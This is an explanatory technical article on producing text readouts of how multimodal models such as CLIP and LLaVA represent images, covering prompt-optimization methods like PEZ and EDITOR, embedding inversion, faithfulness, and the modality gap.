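# Reading out a multimodal model's view of an input by optimizing prompts

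## What does it mean to read out a model's view of an input?

Reading out a multimodal model's view of an input means producing text that describes how the model represents that input internally. A multimodal model is an AI system that handles more than one kind of data, most often images and text. It turns a photograph, for example, into lists of numbers that people cannot read, and everything it does afterwards depends on those numbers. Researchers have found several ways to produce a text description of what the numbers represent, called a readout. It is hard to know when to trust a readout, because it can look like a good caption and still misdescribe what the numbers represent.

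Anyone can caption a photograph of a dog on a red sofa. But we have to examine the model as well as the photograph to find out whether the model's numbers distinguish this dog from a fox, or this sofa from a green one.

### From a photograph to vectors

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Sofa" might be a single token, while a rarer word splits into several. For each token, the model stores a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. A vector that represents something, such as a token, a whole text or an image, is called an embedding. Its length depends on the model. For example, *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) uses two image encoders, one that turns a picture into 512 numbers and one that turns it into 768.

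To compare two embeddings, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths means that only direction counts. For example, suppose each vector had two entries instead of 512. If the photograph is at (4, 3) and a caption is at (3, 4), the products add up to 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For a caption at (−3, 4), the products add up to −12 + 12 = 0, so the two vectors are perpendicular.

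This only makes sense for an image and a text if both are embedded in the same space, as they are in CLIP, a model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step embeds a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every text. Training then raises the cosines of the 32,768 real pairs and lowers those of the more than one billion mismatched pairs. Afterwards, the embeddings of the photograph and the words "a dog on a red sofa" should point in similar directions, and the embedding of "a bowl of soup" should point in a different one.

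CLIP learned to match images with their captions rather than to write captions. Radford and colleagues started with a system that predicted a caption's exact words, but it learned three times more slowly than one that predicted only which words occur, in any order. Switching from predicting words to matching pairs made training another four times as efficient. Because CLIP learned by matching, the image vector only needs to hold whatever separates the right text from the other texts in the batch. If few captions in a batch differ only in the colour of a sofa, training puts little pressure on the encoders to record the colour.

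CLIP's score is also comparative. Before comparing the cosines, the training procedure multiplies them by a learned factor of at most 100. At that maximum, a caption with a cosine of 0.30 gets e⁵, or about 148, times the probability of one with a cosine of 0.25. Adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch would leave these ratios unchanged. A cosine of 0.30 therefore means little without other cosines to compare it with, and it does not mean that the caption is "30 percent right".

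A vision-language model, or VLM, answers questions about a picture in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a basic example, LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model called Vicuna. The image encoder produces a grid of vectors Z for different parts of the picture. A learned matrix W converts them, H = W · Z, into vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model receives these image vectors and the word vectors of the question ("What is on the sofa?") as one sequence, and writes its answer token by token.

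A VLM's image vectors sit where word vectors would sit, and the model processes both with the same machinery. But an image vector need not equal the vector of any actual word. For example, it can represent something dog-like without matching any entry in the vocabulary, so reading image vectors takes more than looking them up.

### Hard prompts and soft prompts

A prompt is whatever text someone gives a model to steer it. A hard prompt, such as "a dog on a red sofa", consists of real tokens from the vocabulary, while a soft prompt replaces the tokens with freely chosen vectors. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced soft prompts of this kind for text-only models. The method places a few extra vectors in front of the input and keeps the model itself frozen. It adjusts the vectors by gradient descent, which calculates how a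 small change in each number would affect the score and then changes the numbers to improve it. For the paper's largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt five vectors long contains 20,480 numbers.

Hard prompts are made of readable tokens, but searching for a good one is awkward because a token can't be changed slightly. CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows more than 10³⁷ possible eight-token prompts. Soft prompts are easy to adjust, but *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) points out that they don't correspond to readable tokens. Optimizing a soft prompt to stand in for the dog photograph therefore replaces one unreadable set of vectors with another, which still has to be turned into words.

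### Three families of readout

One family of methods optimizes a prompt until it matches an image or produces a behaviour. To match an image, Wen and colleagues look for a prompt P that makes the following quantity small for an image x, where f is CLIP's text encoder and g its image encoder:

L(P, x) = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

Their search method, PEZ, adjusts continuous vectors while scoring the real tokens nearest to them. For the dog photograph, the search should ideally end on tokens related to dogs and sofas. The other version optimizes for a behaviour instead of a match to a single image. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, inserts one to three soft vectors of 4,096 numbers each between the image and the text in a frozen VLM, Qwen3-VL. It optimizes the vectors to make the model better at finding objects in specialised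 pictures, such as medical scans or aerial photographs, using ten annotated images per domain. It then asks the model, with the soft vectors in place, to describe the objects it is detecting, and uses those descriptions as the readout.

Embedding inversion starts from a finished vector and looks for the text behind it. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, state the task as finding the text whose embedding has the highest cosine with a given vector e:

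x̂ = arg max over x of cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the encoder that produced e. Their text-only system, vec2text, generates a guess, embeds it, and compares the result with e. A trained corrector then revises the guess, and the process repeats. Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. The attack still works on current commercial embeddings, though less completely in a lighter setting. With at most five rounds of correction, *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from an OpenAI embedding model.

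These numbers have a clear meaning because each text embedding came from one particular text, and a recovered sentence is either that text or it isn't. A photograph has no original sentence. "A dog on a red sofa" and "a terrier resting on a couch" may both be good captions, and no exact match exists to settle which is the better readout. (The border between the two families is also blurry. A search for the hard prompt closest to an image vector is much the same problem as inversion, except that the vector came from a picture.)

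The remaining family of methods trains a decoder, a model that takes in vectors and writes text. In LLaVA's first training stage, for example, Liu and colleagues froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the matrix W between them, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, to make the original captions as probable as possible. Such a decoder can describe a new photograph without a search. When the vectors come from inside another model, the decoder is often called a verbalizer, and it may itself be a full language model that accepts questions. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) study verbalizers for text-only models in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Natural language autoencoders are a related method that adds a second model to rebuild the vector from the description.

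The families differ a good deal in how readable their output is. A search that optimizes only cosine similarity isn't constrained to produce English, so its results can look like gibberish. A decoder trained on real captions writes fluently, but that fluency isn't evidence of accuracy.

### What "believes" can mean

When people say that a model "believes" there is a dog on the sofa, they may mean that the information is present in the vector, that the model uses it, or, when the evidence is a readout, that the text conveys it to a reader. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true without the others.

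The distinction between information being present and being used comes from a wider debate. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates internal states that carry information, states that hold it in a usable format, and states that affect what the system does. Information about sofa colour is present if the vector depends on the colour. A researcher can test this by training a simple classifier on the vectors of many photographs and checking whether it can tell red sofas from green ones.

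The claim that information is present in a vector is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much further processing. A powerful enough decoder can extract information from a model's vector that the model itself never extracts.

Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. Baker and colleagues note that the case for one area of the monkey brain representing motion rests partly on experiments in which interfering with that area changed the animal's judgements of which way dots were moving. The equivalent test for a VLM is to alter the part of the vector that carries colour and see whether the answer changes.

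Suppose someone asks the model whether there is an animal on the sofa, and it answers yes. A classifier finds "dog", "sofa" and "red" in the image vectors. Shifting the colour from red to green leaves the answer as it was, while removing the dog turns it into no. Now consider three made-up readouts:

- "A dog on a red sofa." Everything in it is present, and a reader understands it. As an explanation of the answer it misleads, because the colour played no part.
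- "doggo crimsn settee loung". Each fragment may trace back to something in the vector, and the string may even have the higher cosine. A reader gets only some of it.
- "A dog waits on a red sofa for its owner to come home." This conveys the most, and the owner is nowhere in the vector.

Belief in a fuller sense requires still more. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which is about text-only models, proposes four requirements, each a matter of degree. A belief-like representation should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer, coherent when someone rephrases or negates a sentence, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output.

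Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of why accuracy alone is not enough. Some earlier probes (small models that read a property off another model's vectors) seemed to detect whether a language model took a statement to be true, with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Similarly, a caption that matches a photograph's vector supports at most a claim about presence, and calling that a belief is shorthand.

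### Faithful readouts

A readout is faithful if it accurately describes what the representation encodes and changes when the representation changes. The second condition rules out readouts that are right by chance. A decoder that wrote "a dog on a sofa" for every vector would be right about a photograph of a dog on a sofa but would reveal nothing about the model.

Faithfulness is different from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two should be kept separate. One of their examples, which applies closely to captions, is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. Its explanations will tend to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-written correct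 answers, since both measure what people think the model should have done.

This requirement matters when the model is wrong. If the animal on the sofa is a fox, but the model's vector is what it would be for a dog, the faithful readout is "a dog on a red sofa". A readout that mentioned a fox would misreport the model's view, even though it matched the photograph. Anyone grading readouts against the photograph would mark that readout as correct and miss the model's errors, which are what make a readout worth having. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and recommend asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. This seems right for image readouts, since a method might be reliable about the main object but unreliable about colour.

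### How readouts go wrong

Three kinds of failure recur across these methods.

An optimizer artifact is a feature of the text that comes from the search rather than the representation. The search's starting tokens, random seed, number of token positions and stopping point can all affect the text. Suppose one run on the dog photograph ends with "terrier couch" and another, from a different start, ends with "puppy settee velvet". The image vector was the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the search, and "velvet" may well be an artifact.

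An off-manifold solution lies outside the manifold, which is the region of vectors or texts that the model met in training and usually a small part of the whole space. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a text-only language model receives only the vectors of real tokens in training, so it never learns how to handle the space between them. An optimizer moves wherever the score improves, including into that space. Hard prompts can also be off-manifold, because a string of real tokens can still be unlike anything a person would write. An off-manifold prompt can have a high cosine with the dog photograph without having anything to do with dogs.

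The decoder prior is what a text decoder tends to write regardless of the vector it is given. Captions of dogs on sofas often mention sleeping, so a decoder trained on them may add "sleeping" to the caption of a dog that is awake. A verbalizer that is itself a language model has a much larger prior, its knowledge of the world. Li and colleagues illustrate the risk with a question about which country a person called Alice comes from. The verbalizer may recover the name "Alice" from the other model's vectors and then supply the country from its own knowledge. The answer then doesn't show whether the other model had that information.

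Search methods are most prone to optimizer artifacts and off-manifold solutions, while trained decoders are most prone to bias from their own priors. Methods like vec2text can have both problems because they use a trained model to propose text and then select among its proposals by cosine similarity.

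## How is a prompt optimized to match an image?

CLIP's training kept the pairs of images and captions fixed and adjusted the two encoders. A prompt search does the reverse. It freezes the encoders and adjusts the text until the text's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the image's. For a prompt P and an image x, the loss is again

L(P, x) = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

P is a sequence of vectors, one for each token position. The text encoder f turns P into a single embedding to compare with the image embedding g(x).

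This formula doesn't reward grammar, truth or readability, so how readable the result is depends on the rest of the method. The earliest tools let the vectors take any values, PEZ scores only real tokens, and several newer methods start from a captioning model's draft.

### Free vectors and the "CLIP opinion"

The simplest method starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them by gradient ascent on the cosine, which is the same as gradient descent on the loss.

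Hobbyists have built tools on this idea that print a "CLIP opinion" of a picture. *CLIP-gradient-ascent-embeddings* (zer0int, 2024) works on 13 candidates at once by default and keeps the best version rather than the last. It saves the optimized embeddings in one file and the best tokens, which make up the "opinion", in another. In one example, zer0int passed the embeddings for a picture of a cat to an image generator and described part of the result as "the usual CLIP text gibberish", a mash-up of "cat" and "shoe".

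"Opinion" is a generous name for this, since the 13 candidates can end in 13 different lists of tokens for the same image.

Wen and colleagues point out that the obvious way to turn free vectors into words, replacing each one with the nearest token at the end, badly damages a prompt that worked well in its soft form. The reader then sees a prompt that the search never scored. In *EDITOR*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured a cosine of only 0.167 between the optimized embeddings and their rounded versions, which is not far from perpendicular.

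### PEZ, step by step

PEZ avoids that problem by scoring real tokens at every step, while keeping a continuous copy of the prompt in the background:

1. Pick random tokens from the vocabulary and copy their vectors into P.
2. For each vector in P, find the nearest token vector. Call the resulting row P′.
3. Run P′ through the text encoder, and calculate the loss and its gradient at P′.
4. Apply that gradient to P, the continuous copy: P ← P − γ · gradient, where γ is the step size, or learning rate.
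5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then find the nearest tokens one last time and print them.

For CLIP, Wen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and 3,000 steps.

A made-up example shows what the continuous copy is for. Suppose the prompt has one position, vectors have two entries, and the text encoder passes its input through unchanged (a real one does a great deal more). The image embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and the vocabulary has three tokens:

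| Token | Vector | Cosine with image | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| sofa | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The search happens to start at "soup", so P and P′ are both (1, 0). For vectors of length 1, the gradient of the loss is cos · P′ − g(x), which here is 0.6 · (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0, −0.8). With γ = 0.25, the update gives

P = (1, 0) − 0.25 · (0, −0.8) = (1, 0.2)

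The squared distance from this point is 0.04 to "soup" and 0.20 to "dog". The nearest token is still "soup", so the prompt hasn't changed and the next gradient is the same as before. But the continuous copy has moved, and the second update takes it to (1, 0.4). The squared distance is now 0.16 to "soup" and 0.08 to "dog", so the prompt switches to "dog" and the loss drops from 0.40 to 0.04.

A method that rounded after each update and discarded the remainder would move from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), round back to (1, 0), and repeat this forever. Earlier methods do get stuck like this. Wen and colleagues found that two of them did hardly better than random prompts at low learning rates, while PEZ worked at rates from 0.001 to 100. PEZ's advantage is small when the rates are well chosen, so the main benefit of the continuous copy is reliability.

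The copy can also make the prompt switch from a better word to a worse one. In the example, "dog" isn't a perfect match, so its gradient isn't zero, and each further update moves P by (−0.042, 0.056). After twelve of these updates, P is at (0.496, 1.072), where the nearest token is "sofa" and the loss is back up to 0.20. The next update returns to "dog", but a run that stopped just before it would print "sofa". Keeping the best prompt so far, as zer0int's tool does, prevents this, but doesn't address the choice of starting tokens.

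### Words, fragments and emoji

For a picture of a campfire under the Milky Way, PEZ returned "prevmaverick ask figurative ecuador ntvmilkyway campfire". The end of the string names the two main things in the picture, but a reader who hadn't seen the picture couldn't tell that "campfire" is right and "ecuador" is probably meaningless. Another prompt contained a maple-leaf emoji, which Wen and colleagues take to stand for the trees at the side of the image and its colours. They may be right, but they could see the image when they interpreted the emoji.

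Some of the clutter arises because PEZ fills every position with a token, so even a picture with two main subjects gets a full-length prompt. The words lack order for a different reason. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that CLIP-style training doesn't require sensitivity to word order, and that an unordered bag of words can be enough to train a strong image model. A scattered list can therefore score about as well as a sentence, so raising the score doesn't require putting the words in order.

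A non-word in an optimized prompt can matter while an ordinary English word is filler, so keeping only the real words can discard something important. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the prompt "translucent abyss assaulted surfing featured regrann nbappinterest" makes an image generator draw a surfer inside a wave. The generator did just as well without "assaulted" and "nbappinterest". Without "regrann", which isn't a recognized word, a second person could appear or the surfboard could break up. This removal test is limited as evidence about readouts because it shows how the generator responds to "regrann", but not what in CLIP's image embedding led the search to that token.

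### Testing a prompt by drawing from it

Wen and colleagues tested the prompts by giving them to Stable Diffusion, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text. They then compared each generated image with the original by taking the cosine between the two images' embeddings, using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search. The test used 100 images from each of four collections: LAION (pictures from the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated art).

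| Method | Length | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 tokens | 0.697 | 0.677 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| PEZ, best of 5 starts | 8 tokens | 0.705 | 0.692 | 0.614 | 0.722 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 tokens | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator, short | 8 tokens | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 vectors | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

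CLIP Interrogator, a popular tool, starts with a caption written by the captioning model BLIP. It then adds the phrases with the highest CLIP scores from a ready-made bank until the prompt reaches CLIP's limit of 77 tokens. The bank includes 5,265 artists' names and about 101,000 phrases from prompt writers. PEZ nearly matches the Interrogator on LAION with about a tenth of the tokens and no captioner. PEZ does better on Celeb-A because the bank has few words for real faces. The bank also accounts for much of the Interrogator's lead on art. When Wen and colleagues restricted PEZ to tokens from the bank, its Lexica.art score rose from 0.711 to 0.740.

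The second row of the table shows that choosing the lowest-loss result of five starts improves every score, so the five starts don't all lead to the same prompt. A readout from a single PEZ run is therefore one of several possible texts.

Wen and colleagues report that the soft prompt transfers poorly to Stable Diffusion, but they don't test why. The result is surprising because free vectors can represent anything tokens can, so they should be able to reach at least as low a loss, and Stable Diffusion uses the same text encoder as the CLIP model in the search. One possible cause is a difference in how the two systems use the encoder. CLIP's loss depends on a single summary vector, taken from the end of the text, while Stable Diffusion receives the encoder's output at every position. The search therefore controls only the summary vector. With free inputs, the other outputs can end up far from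 those the generator was trained on, while real tokens limit how strange they can get.

Textual inversion, an older relative of these methods, fits this explanation. It also learns a free vector, a "pseudo-word" for some object or style, but it optimizes the vector through the image generator itself, by how well the generator can reconstruct the example images. The result works in that generator but still isn't a readable word. The developer Ethan Smith points out that the vector can grow so long that it overpowers the other tokens in the prompt and more or less stores the example images. Smith's alternative optimizes the vector through CLIP alone and gets usable, somewhat less exact results in about 15 seconds, so vectors optimized through CLIP don't always fail in a generator. Smith starts from several captioned images rather than one image without a caption, which may leave less room for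 vectors that fit only a single embedding.

PH2P, a method from 2024, optimizes hard prompts directly against Stable Diffusion's loss and delays rounding them to real tokens. In the *EDITOR* experiments it beat PEZ on MS COCO, 0.789 to 0.745, but it is very slow. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed it at almost ten hours per image, against about three minutes for PEZ. Its prompts also seem to suit only the generator that produced them, which makes it hard to call them descriptions of the image. Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *PROVE*, gave PH2P's prompts to a newer generator, FLUX.1, and compared the resulting images with the originals using DINO, an image model trained without text. The average similarity on MS COCO was 0.033, close to none, while plain BLIP captions scored 0.426.

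Wen and colleagues also varied the prompt length from 4 to 64 tokens. Longer prompts always lowered the loss, but the generated images stopped improving, and 16 tokens worked best. They call this overfitting. Each extra token gives the search another way to raise the cosine similarity with one particular encoder, and once the prompt covers the main content, further gains depend increasingly on that encoder's peculiarities. When the prompt is used as a readout, the last few hundredths of cosine similarity may therefore be the least trustworthy part. The search also fills every position it is given, so a 64-token prompt doesn't show that the image embedding contains 64 tokens' worth of content that words can express.

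### Why the cosine never gets near 1

In that experiment, the loss stayed between roughly 0.52 and 0.60, so the cosine was only about 0.40 to 0.48. Using a different CLIP model, Liu and colleagues measured cosines between 0.21 and 0.35 on three image collections for five methods, including some that write fluent captions. Most of the gap between these values and a perfect match of 1 has nothing to do with the quality of the text.

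The cause is the modality gap: in models like CLIP, image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. A common measure, used for example in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

gap = ‖ mean of g(image) − mean of f(text) ‖

A simplified case shows how a model can have such a gap and still match captions well. Suppose one entry of every embedding only marks the type of input, +0.6 for images and −0.6 for texts, and the remaining entries, with a combined length of 0.8, carry the content. When a caption's content matches the image's exactly, the cosine is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28. When the content is unrelated (perpendicular), it is 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. No caption can score above 0.28, yet the right caption still beats every wrong one. Since CLIP's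 training depends only on the differences between cosines, the constant −0.36 costs it nothing. As *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) puts the general point, CLIP aligns paired samples without requiring the two distributions to coincide. (It also warns that the distance between averages captures only part of the separation, because the two clouds of points differ in shape too.)

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews the proposed explanations. The original, from 2022, is that randomly initialized encoders each place their outputs in a narrow cone, and training preserves the separation between the cones. Others blame the training loss itself, too little training, or the mismatch between what an image contains and what its caption mentions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in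 multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes experiments that rule out both initialization and differences in the data as causes. In these experiments, an extra training term narrowed the gap. Narrowing it after training is less promising. According to the 2025 review, shifting all embeddings of one type by a constant and removing the few dimensions responsible for the gap could both make the model worse at its tasks.

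Because of the gap, a cosine of 0.3 may be close to the highest that any ordinary text can reach, so it is fairest to compare an optimized prompt's score with the scores of real captions in the same model.

The gap also lets a free-vector search lower its loss without capturing the image's content. In the simplified case, if the optimizer changes a text's marker entry from −0.6 to +0.6 and the text's content is unrelated to the image, the cosine is 0 + 0.36 = 0.36, which is higher than the perfect caption's 0.28. The resulting embedding would resemble images in general but contain nothing specific to this one. How far real soft prompts can do this depends on which embeddings the text encoder can output.

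### Starting from a caption

Newer methods mostly solve the readability problem by using a model that already writes English. In *EDITOR*, for example, BLIP writes a caption, and Stable Diffusion's text encoder turns it into an embedding. The method then adjusts this embedding for about 1,000 steps so that Stable Diffusion, starting from fixed noise, redraws the target image as closely as possible. A trained vec2text-style decoder converts the adjusted embedding into text. Because the search works on the encoder's output, it never has to round to the nearest token. The decoded text's embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.737 with the optimized one, compared with 0.167 for rounding.

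*EDITOR*'s prompts are far more readable than PEZ's. Perplexity, a standard measure of readability, is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. On MS COCO, *EDITOR*'s prompts had a perplexity of 81 and PEZ's had 8,838. *EDITOR* also scored higher on image similarity, 0.796 to 0.745.

However, *EDITOR* no longer uses CLIP's image encoder in its search; its loss compares pixels instead. At best, its text describes an input that makes Stable Diffusion generate the image, not how an image encoder represents that image.

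Li and colleagues also tested how much the initial caption contributes, by running *EDITOR* without it and by giving the same advantage to PEZ and PH2P:

| Method | Image similarity, random start | Image similarity, caption start | Perplexity, random start | Perplexity, caption start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDITOR | 0.658 | 0.784 | 159 | 103 |
| PEZ | 0.714 | 0.713 | 15,663 | 2,953 |
| PH2P | 0.735 | 0.744 | 9,164 | 7,350 |

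Without the caption, *EDITOR* falls below PEZ. BLIP's captions alone scored 0.720 in a separate comparison on the same collection, so they seem to have done better than optimization without a caption, though the samples may not be identical. Readable text can still describe the image poorly. Judging by perplexity, *EDITOR*'s text stays readable from a random start, when its content is worst, because the decoder produces English whatever embedding it receives.

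In the PEZ row, starting from a caption made little difference to image similarity, but perplexity fell by four fifths and the text moved closer to the original prompts. Li and colleagues' conclusion that the caption start makes little difference to PEZ therefore holds for image similarity but not for the wording. With the same image and encoder, prompts with noticeably different words got the same similarity score, and part of the starting caption evidently survived perhaps 3,000 steps of search.

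It can also be impossible to tell which component caused an error. For an image generated from a prompt about a slice of pie on a white plate, *EDITOR* recovered text that mentions "a piece of cake". BLIP may have misidentified the pie as cake, the search may have drifted toward cake, or the decoder may have been biased toward the more common phrase.

Dual Inversion finds a text prompt without gradient search. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, describes the content of the image, and CLIP picks the best-matching terms from a word bank covering medium, style, lighting and quality. A language model combines the description and the terms into candidate prompts, and CLIP selects the one with the highest cosine similarity to the image. A second stage runs the image generator backwards to recover noise from which it could have produced the image.

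Dual Inversion's prompts had the highest CLIP cosines of any method that Liu and colleagues tested, at about 0.35. This is partly because the method picks its final prompt by CLIP cosine, and the highest cosine rises with the number of candidates. Comparing the generated images with the original is a better test. On a collection of AI-generated art, Dual Inversion scored 0.928 for image similarity with the recovered noise and 0.807 with the prompt alone. VGD, an earlier method in which CLIP scores steer a language model as it writes, scored 0.806 in the same setting. Dual Inversion's prompts matched the target embedding better than VGD's (0.353 against 0.297), but the images they produced were no closer to the original. Nearly all the visible improvement came from the recovered noise.

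Starting the search from a caption can weaken the claim that the text came from the representation. In the earlier example, CLIP's image encoder represents a fox as a dog. A search that starts from random tokens can get the word "fox" only from the encoders. But a captioner that correctly identifies the animal writes "a fox on a red sofa" before the search begins. The word then stays unless the search removes it, and the PEZ results suggest that a search can leave much of its starting text in place. If "fox" remains, the final text describes the photograph correctly but misreports how CLIP represents it.

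A high score is no evidence that a prompt came out of CLIP, because prompts written without access to CLIP's embedding of the image can score as well as, or better than, those found by searching through CLIP. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL write 60 prompts for each image without that access, and kept the one whose generated images scored best. This method reached an image similarity of 0.79 on both MS COCO and LAION, against 0.73 and 0.63 for PEZ. It only tied with PEZ on celebrity portraits, and differences between image generators may explain some of its lead on the other datasets.

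When CLIP selects among candidates, the result may still reflect its embedding in a weaker sense, because the embedding was used to reject some of them. *PROVE* makes this filtering more precise by checking one claim at a time. A vision-language model proposes details about each object, and CLIP compares the relevant part of the image with the object's name alone and with the name plus the detail. The method keeps the detail if adding it doesn't lower the cosine similarity by more than a set margin. It allows some drop because CLIP's score depends mostly on the object noun and tends to fall as a description gets more specific, even when the description is correct. Counts and positions come from an object detector without this check, since CLIP handles both poorly.

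Mallick and colleagues ran a security test that also bears on faithfulness. They made changes to images that were too slight to notice but were chosen to push CLIP's embedding as far as possible from the original. A faithful readout of CLIP should have changed a lot. With *PROVE*'s prompts, the similarity between generated and original images on MS COCO fell only from 0.660 to 0.654. The attack targeted the embedding of the whole image, so CLIP's checks on smaller regions may have been less affected. But the main reason, which Mallick and colleagues give, is that the captioner and the detector don't depend on CLIP, so they still described the picture correctly. This independence makes *PROVE* a robust way to recover prompts, but it also makes its text a poor guide to what CLIP represents.

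## Can text match an embedding closely and still be wrong?

Text can match an embedding closely and still be wrong, because there are far more token sequences than sensible descriptions, and nonsensical sequences can also have high cosine similarity to the embedding. CLIP's vocabulary allows about 3.5 × 10³⁷ eight-token prompts, and the text encoder maps each to a vector of a few hundred numbers.

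### Why a search finds nonsense before sentences

The count alone doesn't prove that many prompts have nearly the same embedding. If each prompt's embedding pointed in a random direction in the 512-dimensional space, the chance of a cosine of at least 0.9 with a given target would be about 10⁻¹⁸⁶, so even 3.5 × 10³⁷ prompts would almost certainly not include a match. But text embeddings cluster in one region, and many differences between texts barely change their embeddings. If the embeddings varied in only 30 independent directions, the chance would be about 3 × 10⁻¹², and roughly 10²⁶ prompts would reach 0.9.

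Very few of those prompts would be sentences. If 100 different tokens could sensibly fill each of the eight positions, which is probably generous, there would be 10¹⁶ sensible prompts, or one in every 3.5 × 10²¹ possible prompts. A sentence about the right subject is much more likely to score well than a random string, but there are vastly more nonsense strings. Eight different tokens also have 40,320 possible orders, and if the encoder is not very sensitive to order, nearly all of the high-scoring ones are ungrammatical.

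A search also tests almost none of this space. In 3,000 steps, PEZ scores at most 3,000 prompts, following the gradient from its starting point. Getting from a jumble to a sentence might require changing several tokens at once, and the prompts in between could score worse than the jumble.

### A test with a known answer

The cleanest way to test such a search is to use a target whose text is already known. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) embedded 100 random MS COCO captions with CLIP's text encoder. For each caption, they ran PEZ from random tokens to search for text with the same embedding. Because the target is a text embedding, the modality gap doesn't limit the score, and the original caption has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the target.

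They tested three sizes of CLIP, each in a standard version and in a "robust" version that they had trained to resist small changes to the text:

| Encoder | Version | Cosine | Words recovered | Tokens recovered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | standard | 0.89 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | robust | 0.95 | 46.4% | 52.0% | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | standard | 0.86 | 33.5% | 34.1% | 8.9 |
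| ViT-H/14 | robust | 0.93 | 49.0% | 50.3% | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | standard | 0.94 | 43.7% | 48.1% | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | robust | 0.96 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 12.2 |

With the standard ViT-L/14 encoder, the texts had a cosine of 0.89 with the captions but contained only about a third of the captions' words. Even that fraction overstates the success a little, because the measure counts "a" and "with" the same as "kitchen", ignores word order, and doesn't penalize invented words.

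BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, accounts for word order by counting runs of consecutive words that two texts share. It doesn't rise with the cosine across models. Among the standard encoders, ViT-g/14 has the highest cosine and the lowest BLEU. It also has a slightly higher cosine than the robust ViT-H/14 (0.94 against 0.93) but does worse on every measure of the text. With 100 captions and BLEU scores this low, some of these differences may be noise. Still, a cosine of 0.94 isn't enough on its own to judge how much of a text to believe.

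Many of the recovered texts are obviously broken, so readers can see that something went wrong. For the caption "An image of a hotel bathroom that is ugly", standard ViT-g/14 gave "apparent nicely tered hotel bathroom containing looking ugly pfmage". More troubling, for "A clean kitchen with the windows white and open", the same encoder gave "view of a white kitchen and nicely clean windows". This is readable English with most of the content words right, but it swaps "clean" and "white", and a reader would have no reason to suspect the error from the text alone.

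### What robust training changes

The robust encoders did better on every measure. Their training method, LEAF, searches for a one-character change to each caption that moves the embedding a long way. It tries 50 random positions, picks the one where a change moves the embedding most, and then tries 50 random characters there. LEAF then trains the encoder to embed the changed caption close to the original encoder's embedding of the unchanged one.

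In the standard ViT-L/14 encoder, the worst one-character changes that the attack found in 100 news texts moved the embedding by a squared distance of about 58, compared with about 24 after LEAF training. This probably explains why the search improves. When a stray character can move an embedding that far, the search can use meaningless fragments to raise the cosine similarity in many ways. Robust training removes some of those ways, so the search has to rely more on the caption's actual words.

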